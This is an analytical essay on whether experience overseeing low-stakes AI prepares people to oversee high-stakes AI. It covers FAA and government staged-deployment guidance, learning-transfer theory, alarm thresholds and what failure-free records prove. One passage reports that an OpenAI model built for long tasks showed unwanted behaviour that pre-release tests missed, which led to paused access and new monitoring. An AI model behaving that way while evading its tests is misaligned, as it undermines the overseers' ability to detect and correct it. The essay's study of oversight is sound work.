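# Does Experience Overseeing Low-Stakes AI Prepare People for High-Stakes AI?

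## The strategy of starting with low-stakes uses

Staged deployment means introducing a technology first where its errors do little harm, then moving it to uses where they could do more. Aviation regulators, governments and AI companies all recommend some version of it for artificial intelligence. One reason is that the early period shows how a system fails while its errors are still minor. Another is that the people who will supervise AI systems in cockpits, hospitals and benefit offices have little practice at it, and advocates of the strategy expect the early period to give them some. The documents that recommend starting with low-stakes uses give little space to whether that practice still helps once errors become more harmful.

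"Stakes" here means how much harm an undetected error does and how far anyone can undo it.

### Aviation's ladder

The most detailed version of this strategy comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, sets out seven principles for bringing AI into aircraft, one of which is "Gain experience in lower-risk applications." The agency starts from the "safety continuum", the range of risk that society accepts in different kinds of flying. People expect the highest level of safety from scheduled airliners but accept more risk from experimental aircraft and small drones. AI can therefore be used first in these lower-risk aircraft, without the proof that an airliner would need, and what engineers and officials learn there can shape the methods they later apply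 to airliners.

The FAA combines this with another scale, which ranks the functions inside an aircraft. Engineers assess what would happen if a function failed or malfunctioned, and this sets its design assurance level, which is how rigorously the maker must develop and check it. The levels run from A to E and match five classes of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large passenger aircraft, defines the classes and gives a rough limit on how often each may occur.

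| Class of failure | Typical effect | Level | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | E | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | D | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | C | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | About 1 in 10 million |
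| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | A | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up from "minor" cuts the tolerated failure rate a hundredfold, so a catastrophic failure has to be about a million times rarer than a minor one. These classes measure stakes, regardless of how hard the function is to perform. They depend on where the software runs. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could cause a small drone to lose control, whereas on an airliner a failure that prevents safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic.

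The FAA plans to allow AI first in functions whose failure would be minor, then in more critical ones as experience grows. A company brings a specific project, and it and the agency agree in an "issue paper" what evidence will be enough. After several such projects, the FAA turns the common elements into general guidance, beginning with low-criticality systems. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), a presentation by the agency's chief scientific adviser on AI, described this as moving from specific projects to generalised understanding. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for high-criticality systems might be possible in three to five years, and only for AI whose behaviour stays fixed once it is in service.

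Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, provided an early test of this strategy. In a product that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, it replaced a heavy conventional calculation with a small neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Collins deliberately chose this function as a level D trial because it only advises and the pilot stays in charge. The company documented the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The trial gave engineers and officials experience in judging evidence about a neural network before it flies, which is a different skill from the one a pilot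 needs to decide in the air whether to distrust it.

There is still no agreed way to extend approval to AI in the most critical aircraft systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no AI components at levels A or B. The first release of a joint international standard, then due in mid-2026, was to cover only C and D. In September, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that EASA had since begun moving toward requirements for particular domains. The FAA calls its roadmap a living document, but Version I still appears to be current at the end of 2026, and in late September the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report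 of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

In its roadmap, the FAA says it still needs research on how to scale from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones. It thus recommends starting with low-criticality systems while treating the move to critical ones as unsolved, which seems right. Industry is less cautious. In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association endorses "starting small" and expects early experience with low-criticality systems to inform the rules for critical ones. The association's members build these systems and gain from early approvals.

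### The same advice for offices and AI companies

Advice outside aviation is looser. The Australian Government's *Start small and build momentum*, a page for workplace teams, recommends choosing a low-risk task where AI can "assist, not decide". It also advises teams to agree on what good output looks like before they begin, keep trials short and easy to review, and share what went wrong as well as what worked.

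The Australian Government's companion *Guidance for AI adoption* asks organisations to match oversight to the system's autonomy and to the stakes. That might mean automated monitoring for low-stakes systems and mandatory human review for high-stakes ones. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but it means the early stage may not train people. An organisation that follows the advice to the letter could spend a year letting software monitor its low-stakes systems, then ask its staff to review high-stakes decisions by hand, which they have not yet practised. The guidance does not rely on experience alone, however, because it separately tells organisations to train overseers in a system's limits and failure points.

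OpenAI calls its version of this strategy "iterative deployment". In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it before the next arrives. He traces the idea to 2019, when the company worried about releasing the language model GPT-2 (a "misplaced worry", he now writes), and adds that it is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that if AI arrives as a series of gradually more useful systems, people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, whereas they could only rehearse for a single sudden jump.

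The FAA keeps the kind of technology roughly constant and raises the consequences of failure, whereas OpenAI raises the capability of the system. The stakes then rise too, because people give more capable systems more important work. A supervisor therefore faces both a new system and a new level of risk at each step. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

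The newest evidence for this strategy comes from a limited release inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff using a model built for long autonomous tasks saw unwanted behaviour that the tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and a new monitoring system, and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that restricted use exposes faults that testing misses, and it shows an organisation improving its tools. It is less informative about whether the individual supervisors got better at their job, and OpenAI does not claim that they did.

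### What a low-stakes period could teach, and to whom

These examples run together three possible products of an early period, and they last for different lengths of time.

Low-stakes use provides evidence about the AI system, such as how often it errs and in what kinds of cases. This evidence is specific to a particular system in a particular use. Under EASA's guidance, for instance, a change in the hardware or software platform that runs a model requires a new analysis, and earlier certification does not automatically carry over. How much an error-free record shows about a riskier use is a separate statistical question.

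Low-stakes use can also build skill in the people who supervise AI. That skill can remain useful when the software changes, but an organisation loses it when staff leave, and it may apply to fewer situations than it seems to. The FAA writes that it cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience to oversee AI. To build the skill among its own officials, it has been hiring specialists and setting up a network where staff can learn from one another.

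The third is institutional routine, such as incident reports, a register of the AI systems in use, a named person authorized to switch one off, and a way to keep working when that happens. Routines survive staff turnover better than skill does. But an incident process is hard to judge until it has handled an incident, and a low-stakes period may pass without one.

Skill and routine together make up oversight competence. This is the ability of people and organisations to notice when an AI system is wrong, judge when to look closely, step in effectively and learn from what happened. An office that uses AI to draft replies to customers needs all four. A clerk notices that a draft promises a refund the company does not offer. She cannot check every line of the three hundred drafts in the queue, so she also has to choose which ones to compare with the company's policy. Stepping in may mean correcting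 one reply or halting the queue, and to halt it she needs the authority and another way to get replies out. Afterwards, someone has to find the earlier replies with the same mistake and change the instructions or the checks.

A low-stakes period gives people uneven practice in these abilities. The clerk may get plenty of practice at spotting wrong refunds but almost none at halting the queue, because a wrong letter rarely justifies it. In a hospital or a control room, whether to stop the system could be the most important decision.

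### Stakes are not difficulty

People often say "start with something simple" when they mean "start with something safe", but difficulty and stakes vary separately. Difficulty is how hard it is to do a task, or to tell a right output from a wrong one. Deciding whether an AI system has correctly attributed an unsigned seventeenth-century poem is hard, but a mistake does little harm. A pharmacist who looks at a draft prescription can easily see that it says "milligrams" instead of "micrograms", but missing the error means a thousandfold overdose. A misspelt name in a marketing email is both easy to catch and harmless. A faint shadow on a scan that the software has passed as healthy is hard to see, and it may be an early tumour, so missing it can be fatal.

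This distinction affects what practice can improve. The supervisor checking the poem needs more knowledge, whereas the pharmacist checking the prescription already knows enough but may have stopped looking. Months of checking low-stakes output could add to a supervisor's knowledge without making her more attentive, and could even make her less attentive. Much of the relevant research compares easy cases with hard ones, because experimenters can vary difficulty in a laboratory more readily than they can put lives at risk. Such studies support conclusions about stakes only indirectly.

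Real programmes tend to give AI harder tasks and less supervision at the same time. The Australian Government gives the example of a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours while a staff member watches, which it rates as low risk. The risk grows when the same chatbot answers more complex questions around the clock without supervision. If staff who managed the first arrangement failed at the second, that alone would not show whether the harder questions or the lack of supervision caused the failure.

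Several other conditions usually change as stakes rise, as in the guidance's contrast between using AI to draft marketing emails and using it to assess job applications.

- The mix of cases changes. Marketing emails resemble one another. Applicants include people with interrupted careers, foreign qualifications and other histories that the early work never presented.
- Errors become harder to reverse. A company can send a correction to a mailing list, but a rejected candidate may have taken another job by the time anyone reconsiders.
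- Adversaries appear. Few people gain by tricking a marketing tool, while an applicant has good reason to write a CV that the software will overrate.
- Errors take longer to surface. Customers complain about a bad email the same day. A biased screening tool could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone notices, as the guidance points out, and the employer never sees how they would have performed.

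Time pressure is the other common change, and aviation is a better example of it. A pilot can take time to consider a suggested cruising altitude but has only seconds to respond to a collision warning. The FAA's definition of a hazardous failure includes a workload so heavy that the crew "cannot be relied upon" to do its tasks accurately or completely, so an emergency at that level can impair the supervisor as well as the machine.

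Each of these changes can happen without the others. A programme could raise the stakes while keeping the cases, pace and feedback much the same, which would give better grounds for expecting earlier practice to carry over.

### The question, and the case for starting low

Suppose three teams take charge of the same high-stakes AI system on the same day. One has spent a year supervising a similar system where errors did little harm and could be reversed, another has spent the year on simulated emergencies with deliberately planted faults, and the third has had no such preparation. The question is how much better, if at all, the first team is than the others at noticing serious errors, looking closely at the right moments, stepping in sooner and learning from what goes wrong. The effect of low-stakes experience may differ across these four abilities, and could be negative for some. A low-stakes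 period might be better than no preparation but worse than a year of simulations.

The best argument for the strategy is that some errors will appear only once people use AI, wherever they start. Testing beforehand will not find them all, as OpenAI's paused model illustrates. Nor can a regulator demand full proof of safety in advance, because, as the FAA admits, nobody has yet settled what kinds of evidence would count as proof for AI. Waiting would not settle it either, since an agency that handles no applications gets no practice at judging them. If people are going to use AI in dangerous settings at all, they must learn either on harmless cases first or on dangerous ones, where errors harm patients or passengers. Even weak transfer, meaning a small effect of practice in one setting on performance in another, is therefore enough to justify starting with low-stakes uses.

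I find no good reply to this as an argument about where to begin.

Starting with low-stakes uses leaves open when to move to higher stakes. At that point, the options are to advance now, prepare people in some other way first, or stay at low stakes. An early period without serious trouble can make advancing look safe even if the supervisors have learned little. It can also make them complacent, since people tend to check less after a run of good performance. Fortune (2025) reported a related criticism from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the company's account of its approach tips the burden of proof toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under a rule like that, a year without trouble on harmless tasks would be enough to justify moving to higher stakes, whether or not anyone had become better at supervising.

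## What theories of learning predict

Whether overseeing low-stakes AI makes people better supervisors of high-stakes AI depends largely on how much the cases have in common. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for more than a century, but most of their experiments varied the material or the difficulty, not the stakes. Their theories therefore apply here mainly where higher stakes also bring new cases, slower feedback or a need for different habits.

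### What two tasks must share

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the belief that practice at careful observation makes people more observant in general. Five people practised marking every word that contained both e and s until they had improved considerably. Before and after this practice, they marked words with other letter pairs, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of capitals. The skill carried over only in part, and accuracy improved most where the new task shared something specific with the old one, such as the letter s or the width of the column. Psychologists call this explanation the theory of identical elements, in which practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two have components in common.

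Speed carried over to new tasks better than accuracy did. After spending about 200 minutes marking French verbs and words containing a and t, one person searched for other letter pairs in a third less time than before, but made 33 errors instead of 7. The experiments were rough and involved only a handful of people. Eight others, who took some of the tests twice with no practice in between, also got faster and missed more words, so practice may not explain all the extra errors. The pattern is still worrying for oversight, because a manager watching a queue of outputs shrink can see how fast reviewers are working but can't see which errors they miss.

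Suppose a clerk moves from checking AI-drafted refund letters to checking AI decisions on disability benefits. Under this theory, she keeps whatever the two jobs share, such as knowing how the review software works and comparing a draft with a written policy. Her knowledge of what a wrong refund looks like would not help. She also would not bring a general talent for noticing AI errors, because under this theory people learn only particular habits of noticing particular things.

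Later researchers called transfer between similar settings "near" and transfer between remote ones "far", and they argued for decades over whether far transfer happens. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argued that the dispute had stalled because researchers had not specified what "far" meant, and it replaced the single distance with nine dimensions. Three describe what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that counts as success (such as speed or accuracy), and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six describe the setting: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the task, the social situation, and the medium, such as writing or speech.

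Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy compares learning and later use on nine dimensions, and stakes are not one of them. If a hospital kept the same staff, software and type of scan, and changed only what doctors did with the results, this would count as fairly near transfer. Moving from overseeing AI on marketing emails to overseeing it on job applications changes the field, the purpose and usually the people involved, so success with the emails is weaker evidence of success with the applications. The taxonomy can't be used to calculate how much weaker, because Barnett and Ceci reject any single figure for the size of far transfer.

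### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

People can also draw false lessons from plentiful experience. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid and was always right, because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease.

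"The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments" compares the setting where people learn with the setting where they later use what they learned. A learning environment is "kind" if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and "wicked" if it differs systematically. The paper's main example is a personnel manager who learns from past hires how well a test predicts performance at work. If the firm hires only high scorers, she never finds out how low scorers would have done. If the new recruits get excellent mentors, they may do well for reasons unrelated to the test. If the local university lowers its admission standards, her experience comes from a pool of applicants that no longer exists.

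A low-stakes AI programme can go wrong in several ways. Reviewers learn only about errors that someone found. A pilot may get the vendor's best engineers and an unusually attentive team, which makes the system look more reliable than it will be in ordinary use. The mix of cases may change before the high-stakes stage begins. People tend to assume that the low-stakes and high-stakes settings match, and larger samples may not correct a systematic mismatch between them. A longer low-stakes period could therefore make supervisors more confident without making them any better at overseeing the cases it left out.

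Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The setting must offer regular cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and the baby's condition soon shows whether a nurse was right. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, because prices already reflect any useful public information.

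Professionals' skill also varies between tasks within their field. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein consider this unevenness typical and warn that people have trouble telling where their own skill ends. For AI oversight, this predicts that reviewers will develop sound instincts about errors that are frequent and promptly pointed out, but may feel just as sure about rare errors they have had no chance to learn to spot.

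According to their article, engineers, weather forecasters and others who face direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their competence and resist giving opinions outside it. If the consequences teach this restraint, people may not learn it from overseeing low-stakes AI.

### Learning when errors cost more

Direct evidence about stakes is scarce, but *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) varied how severely people were penalized for the same mistake. In the first of five experiments, 121 people each completed 60 trials in which they saw a number, chose another number in response and received a score. Everyone had to discover the same relation, but the penalty for missing by a given amount was lenient, intermediate or severe. The severe penalty was fifty times the lenient one.

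In the second half of the experiment, people under intermediate penalties averaged 394 on an accuracy scale where 500 is perfect, compared with 350 under lenient penalties and 339 under severe ones. The researchers argue that people learn little from lenient scores because these hardly distinguish good answers from bad, and that severe scores make almost everything look like failure, so people keep switching strategies. In a later experiment that also showed people the correct answer each time, they learned better under severe penalties than under lenient ones.

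Another comparison looked at scores once everyone was paid for doing well. People who had practised without pay averaged 359, and people who had been given low targets averaged 332. A group told to concentrate on learning how the task worked averaged 397, though they took about 50% longer. The severity of the penalties during practice made no difference at this stage. The sums were only a few dollars, and nobody moved from lenient penalties to severe ones, so the experiment only loosely resembles staged deployment. It does suggest that staff learn more from a low-stakes period if they treat it as training and find out the right answer each time than if they take the low stakes as a reason not to try.

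### How many cases teach anything

Even with good feedback, people need enough cases. Psychologists often describe the learning curve, the change in performance as the number of cases grows, with a "power law of practice". Anderson (1999) gives the usual form, for the time a task takes:

time = A + B × P^(−c)

P is the number of practice trials, A is the time that practice cannot remove, B is the time that it can, and c reflects the rate of learning. Each trial removes less time than the one before. If c is 0.5, the first hundred trials remove 90% of B, but removing 99% takes ten thousand.

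Researchers dispute the exact shape of the learning curve, and *Refining the Law of Practice* favoured a delayed exponential for most kinds of task. The bigger problem for oversight is that each curve describes one task, so when the cases change, the formula can't be used to work out where a person starts on the new curve. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) traced a slump, even in a simple assembly job, to a mismatch between the level of skill and the surroundings in which it was used. This form of the law also describes speed, which is the wrong measure for someone whose job is to catch errors.

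P is therefore easy to overcount. A team that has read 50,000 outputs has had far fewer trials at recognising a serious failure. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a team reviews 50,000 low-stakes outputs in a year and 2% are wrong. If 60% of those 1,000 errors come to light, the team can learn from 600. If 1% of those 600 resemble a serious failure in the later, high-stakes use, the team has had six relevant trials. On a power-law curve with c at 0.5, about 40% of the possible improvement would remain after six trials, compared with less than 0.5% after 50,000.

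The number of instructive cases is the product of four factors: the number of outputs, the error rate, the share of errors that are discovered, and the share of those that resemble a serious failure. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some can change much more than others.

| Change to the example | Instructive cases |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The team reviews twice as many outputs | 12 |
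| Every error comes to light | 10 |
| The AI system is wrong only 0.2% of the time | 0.6 |
| 10% of the errors found resemble a serious failure | 60 |
| Trainers plant 50 realistic serious faults and reveal them all afterwards | 56 |

Doubling the volume would add six instructive cases but require another 50,000 reviews, and perfect detection would add only four. The share of errors that resemble serious ones has the most room to grow, because it starts at 1%. A team can raise it by choosing a low-stakes use whose failures look like the serious ones, or by planting faults so that it doesn't depend on the AI system to make relevant errors. A more reliable system gives the team less practice. If the system were ten times as reliable and errors arrived at random, the team would have a 55% chance of seeing no instructive cases all year.

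The estimate of six instructive cases may also be too high, because it assumes that serious-looking errors are discovered as often as other errors. Some are silent failures, which trigger no warning and pass the routine checks. If only one in ten of the serious-looking errors were discovered, the team would have one instructive case. Even with six cases, at least fourteen reviewers in a team of twenty would see none first-hand. An organisation can learn a good deal from one rare event by studying it closely, but only if someone notices it and tells the others.

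### Sensitivity and the threshold for an alarm

A reviewer who has learned what a serious error looks like still has to decide how suspicious an output must be before she stops it. Signal detection theory separates her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell bad outputs from good ones, from her threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before she stops an output. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more bad outputs but also stops more good ones. She can catch more bad outputs while stopping fewer good ones only if her sensitivity improves.

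*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast screening. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer is above 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she acts at 2% instead, she might find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women, even though she is no better at telling the two groups apart.

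The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Swets and colleagues give a formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. For a reviewer of AI outputs it becomes:

S = (1 − p) / p × F / M

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, F is how much worse it is to stop a correct output than to pass it, and M is how much worse it is to miss an error than to catch it. The reviewer should stop an output when the evidence is at least S times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one.

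Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. S is then 49 divided by 10, or 4.9, so she should stop an output only if the evidence is at least 4.9 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one. If the same work moves to a setting where a missed error is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, S falls to 0.245, and she should stop an output even if the evidence is four times as likely to appear with a correct output as with a wrong one.

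So months of low-stakes practice could make her better at telling good outputs from bad and still leave her with a threshold twenty times too high. The next table shows both thresholds applied to 10,000 high-stakes outputs, 200 of them wrong. In this example, which is also invented, the evidence from good and bad outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. Their centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart for an unpractised reviewer and 2 for a practised one. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed error as a loss of 200.

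| Reviewer | Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Total cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpractised | 4.9, right for low stakes | 76 | 345 | 25,000 |
| Practised | 4.9, right for low stakes | 116 | 356 | 17,000 |
| Unpractised | 0.245, right for high stakes | 191 | 5,630 | 7,500 |
| Practised | 0.245, right for high stakes | 191 | 3,757 | 5,500 |

Practice helps at either threshold, but a practised reviewer who keeps her old threshold incurs more than twice the losses of a beginner who starts with the right one. At the right threshold, the beginner stops more than half of all outputs and raises many false alarms, which many organisations could not cope with. Practice helps at that threshold by removing a third of the false alarms.

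A threshold may be easier to change than a skill, because a manager can explain the new consequences of errors on the first day. The theory gives the right threshold but doesn't predict whether people will adopt it when told to. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out that the right threshold also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of outputs that are wrong. If the high-stakes system is wrong only 0.2% of the time, S is about 2.5, and the old threshold is too high by a factor of two instead of twenty. However, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

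### When practice should help, do little or do harm

These theories predict good transfer when the low-stakes work contains the same kinds of error as the high-stakes work, signalled by the same cues, and when reviewers soon learn whether they were right. For example, a clinic might have staff check AI transcripts of old consultations before they check the ones doctors will use to prescribe. That should work well if someone compares each transcript with the recording, and if staff are told clearly at the switch how much more harm a missed error could do.

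Transfer should be poor when the two stages share little except the software. People who supervised an AI system while it drafted marketing emails will know its menus when it starts to screen job applicants, but they will know hardly anything about unfair rejections. Even another year of supervising emails would not help, because they would not see any rejections.

Harmful transfer requires more overlap between the two settings. People are most likely to apply an old habit where the new setting looks familiar, so the danger is greatest when the outputs look the same but the right response has changed. If well-written drafts were nearly always correct in the low-stakes work, reviewers will have learned to pass them, and they may pass a well-written dosing error too. Reviewers do similar damage when they keep a threshold for raising alarms that they set when mistakes mattered little, or keep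 up a speed they gained by looking less closely. Managers may not anticipate the problem, because a team that works fast and rarely raises false alarms looks experienced.

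## What a good low-stakes record can prove

Managers deciding whether to move an AI system to higher stakes usually have a record of its past performance. Statisticians can calculate how strongly a clean record supports the claim that the system is safe, and the support is weaker than most people expect. The record provides little evidence about the supervisors unless someone also knows how many errors they had a chance to catch.

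These calculations concern how often failures happen. In them, higher stakes mean that failures must be rarer, and greater difficulty means a larger share of hard cases.

### The rule of three

Take a system that fails with the same unknown probability p each time anyone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the one for which:

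(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n independent cases produce no failures.

After 3,000 clean uses, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A system that fails at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models and warns that models with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in how many failures they produce at scale.

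When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged them to keep the same rule in mind. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 6%, but not one of 5%. The rule gives a pessimistic limit, not a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several such limits together gives a figure much more pessimistic than intended.

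The number of cases matters as much as the number of failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined how AI developers report their tests, notes that a failure rate of "0%" reported without the number of cases may not even mean zero failures, since it may be a small rate rounded down.

### How the burden grows with the stakes

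The rule of three gives the number of failure-free hours an aircraft maker would need to meet the FAA's limits if it relied on the record alone.

| Class of failure | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
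| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for a system allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

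They did find that systems with infrequent inputs can be tested much faster than they run in service. If a system receives one input a month in service but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. This is harder for an AI system, even one that advises on only a few cases a day, because testers also have to determine whether each answer is right. For most AI outputs, that takes a person much longer than a tenth of a second.

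The same arithmetic applies to AI models before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. To justify release, the regulator would need at least 915 tests with no harmful result if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The paper considers the smaller number comfortably within reach of existing practice and the larger one out of reach.

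Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the limit in a form that is easier to use. If an observer had no opinion about a system beforehand and has watched it run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Being more confident than that requires good reasons from outside the trial. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but that its makers can test for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the makers would have to be almost as confident of it before the test as after.

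A good history with other systems gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method has worked n times out of n, and nobody had a prior view of how reliable it was, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has moved eight AI systems to higher stakes without trouble should therefore expect a 10% chance of trouble with the ninth, even if the ninth is just like the others.

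Most low-stakes periods turn up failures, which developers then fix. Each fix improves the system less than the last, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one fault can also introduce another. For systems that learn from data, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that repairs may only make the failure rate fluctuate, without lasting improvement.

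### When the mix of cases changes

A longer record can't make up for cases it hardly contains. Engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix of cases a system meets in a given use and how often each occurs. This profile usually changes when the stakes rise.

An AI system might summarise 3,000 documents, three of them handwritten, without a mistake. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on handwritten documents could still be as high as 63%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^3 = 0.05. This hardly matters while only 0.1% of the documents are handwritten, since even that rate would spoil fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries. But if a hospital adopts the system for old patient notes, 20% of which are handwritten, the old bound of 0.1% on the overall failure rate no longer applies, even though the software is the same. The new bound is 20% of 63%, or about 12.6%.

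Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out the general method in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, with nuclear reactor shutdown software in mind. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of event, one of which comes up only six times. The upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is 0.1% if real use has the same mix of events, but it rises to 4% if the rare type becomes more common by ten percentage points.

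The remedy takes few extra tests if someone knows which type of case will become more common. Another 300 tests of the rare type, all passed, lower the bound to about 0.2%. With 300 more passed tests of every type, the original 0.1% bound holds for any shift of up to ten points. An organisation can therefore prepare for higher stakes by seeking out the types of case it will meet there, instead of collecting thousands more of the cases it already has, but only for types it has thought of.

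The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure, which Bishop and Povyakalo list among the conditions in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. This assumption is reasonable for a reactor, where the right response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut down, but less so for a summary or a piece of advice. If people notice only one failure in ten, then 3,000 uses without a known failure give a bound of 1%, ten times the rule-of-three bound. If failures always go unnoticed, the record gives no bound.

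Organisations can avoid much of this problem by having experts check a sample of outputs instead of waiting for complaints. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method in which experts grade answers from a pilot, and the organisation uses the grades to choose a rule for which answers the AI system may release without review. The method sets a maximum error rate for released answers and limits the chance that the chosen rule will exceed it. The experts must grade the kind of answers the rule would release, because those answers could have a high error rate even if the rate across all answers is low.

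### What the record shows about reviewers

An error causes harm only if the AI system makes it and the reviewers miss it. A clean record puts an upper limit on our estimate of how often both happen together, but not on how often either happens.

Two invented offices illustrate this. In one, the AI system is wrong once in 10,000 outputs and the reviewers catch nothing. In the other, the system is wrong once in 100 outputs and the reviewers catch 99% of the errors. Both offices let through one error in 10,000 outputs, and each has about a 74% chance of letting through none in 3,000, so nobody could tell them apart from clean records of that length. Both then take on high-stakes work in which the system is wrong 5% of the time. If the reviewers perform as before, the first office lets through one error in every 20 outputs and the second lets through one in 2,000.

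To measure how well reviewers catch errors, an organisation has to count errors instead of outputs. If 30 errors occurred and the reviewers caught 27, their catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 98%, so they might miss anywhere from one error in fifty to more than one in four. Even if they had caught all 30, their miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. To show that they miss no more than 1%, they would have to catch about 300 errors without missing any. Encountering that many errors would take about 15,000 outputs if the AI system is wrong 2% of the time, and about 150,000 if it is wrong 0.2% of the time.

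There may also have been more than 30 errors, because the reviewers' own records leave out the ones they missed. If 20 more went unnoticed, the catch rate is 54%.

Rechecking outputs that reviewers passed can help, but it takes a lot of checking. Suppose a team passes about 10,000 outputs and catches 27 errors, and an expert then rechecks a random 500 of the passed outputs and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate among the passed outputs could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 missed errors. The team's catch rate could therefore be as low as 31%.

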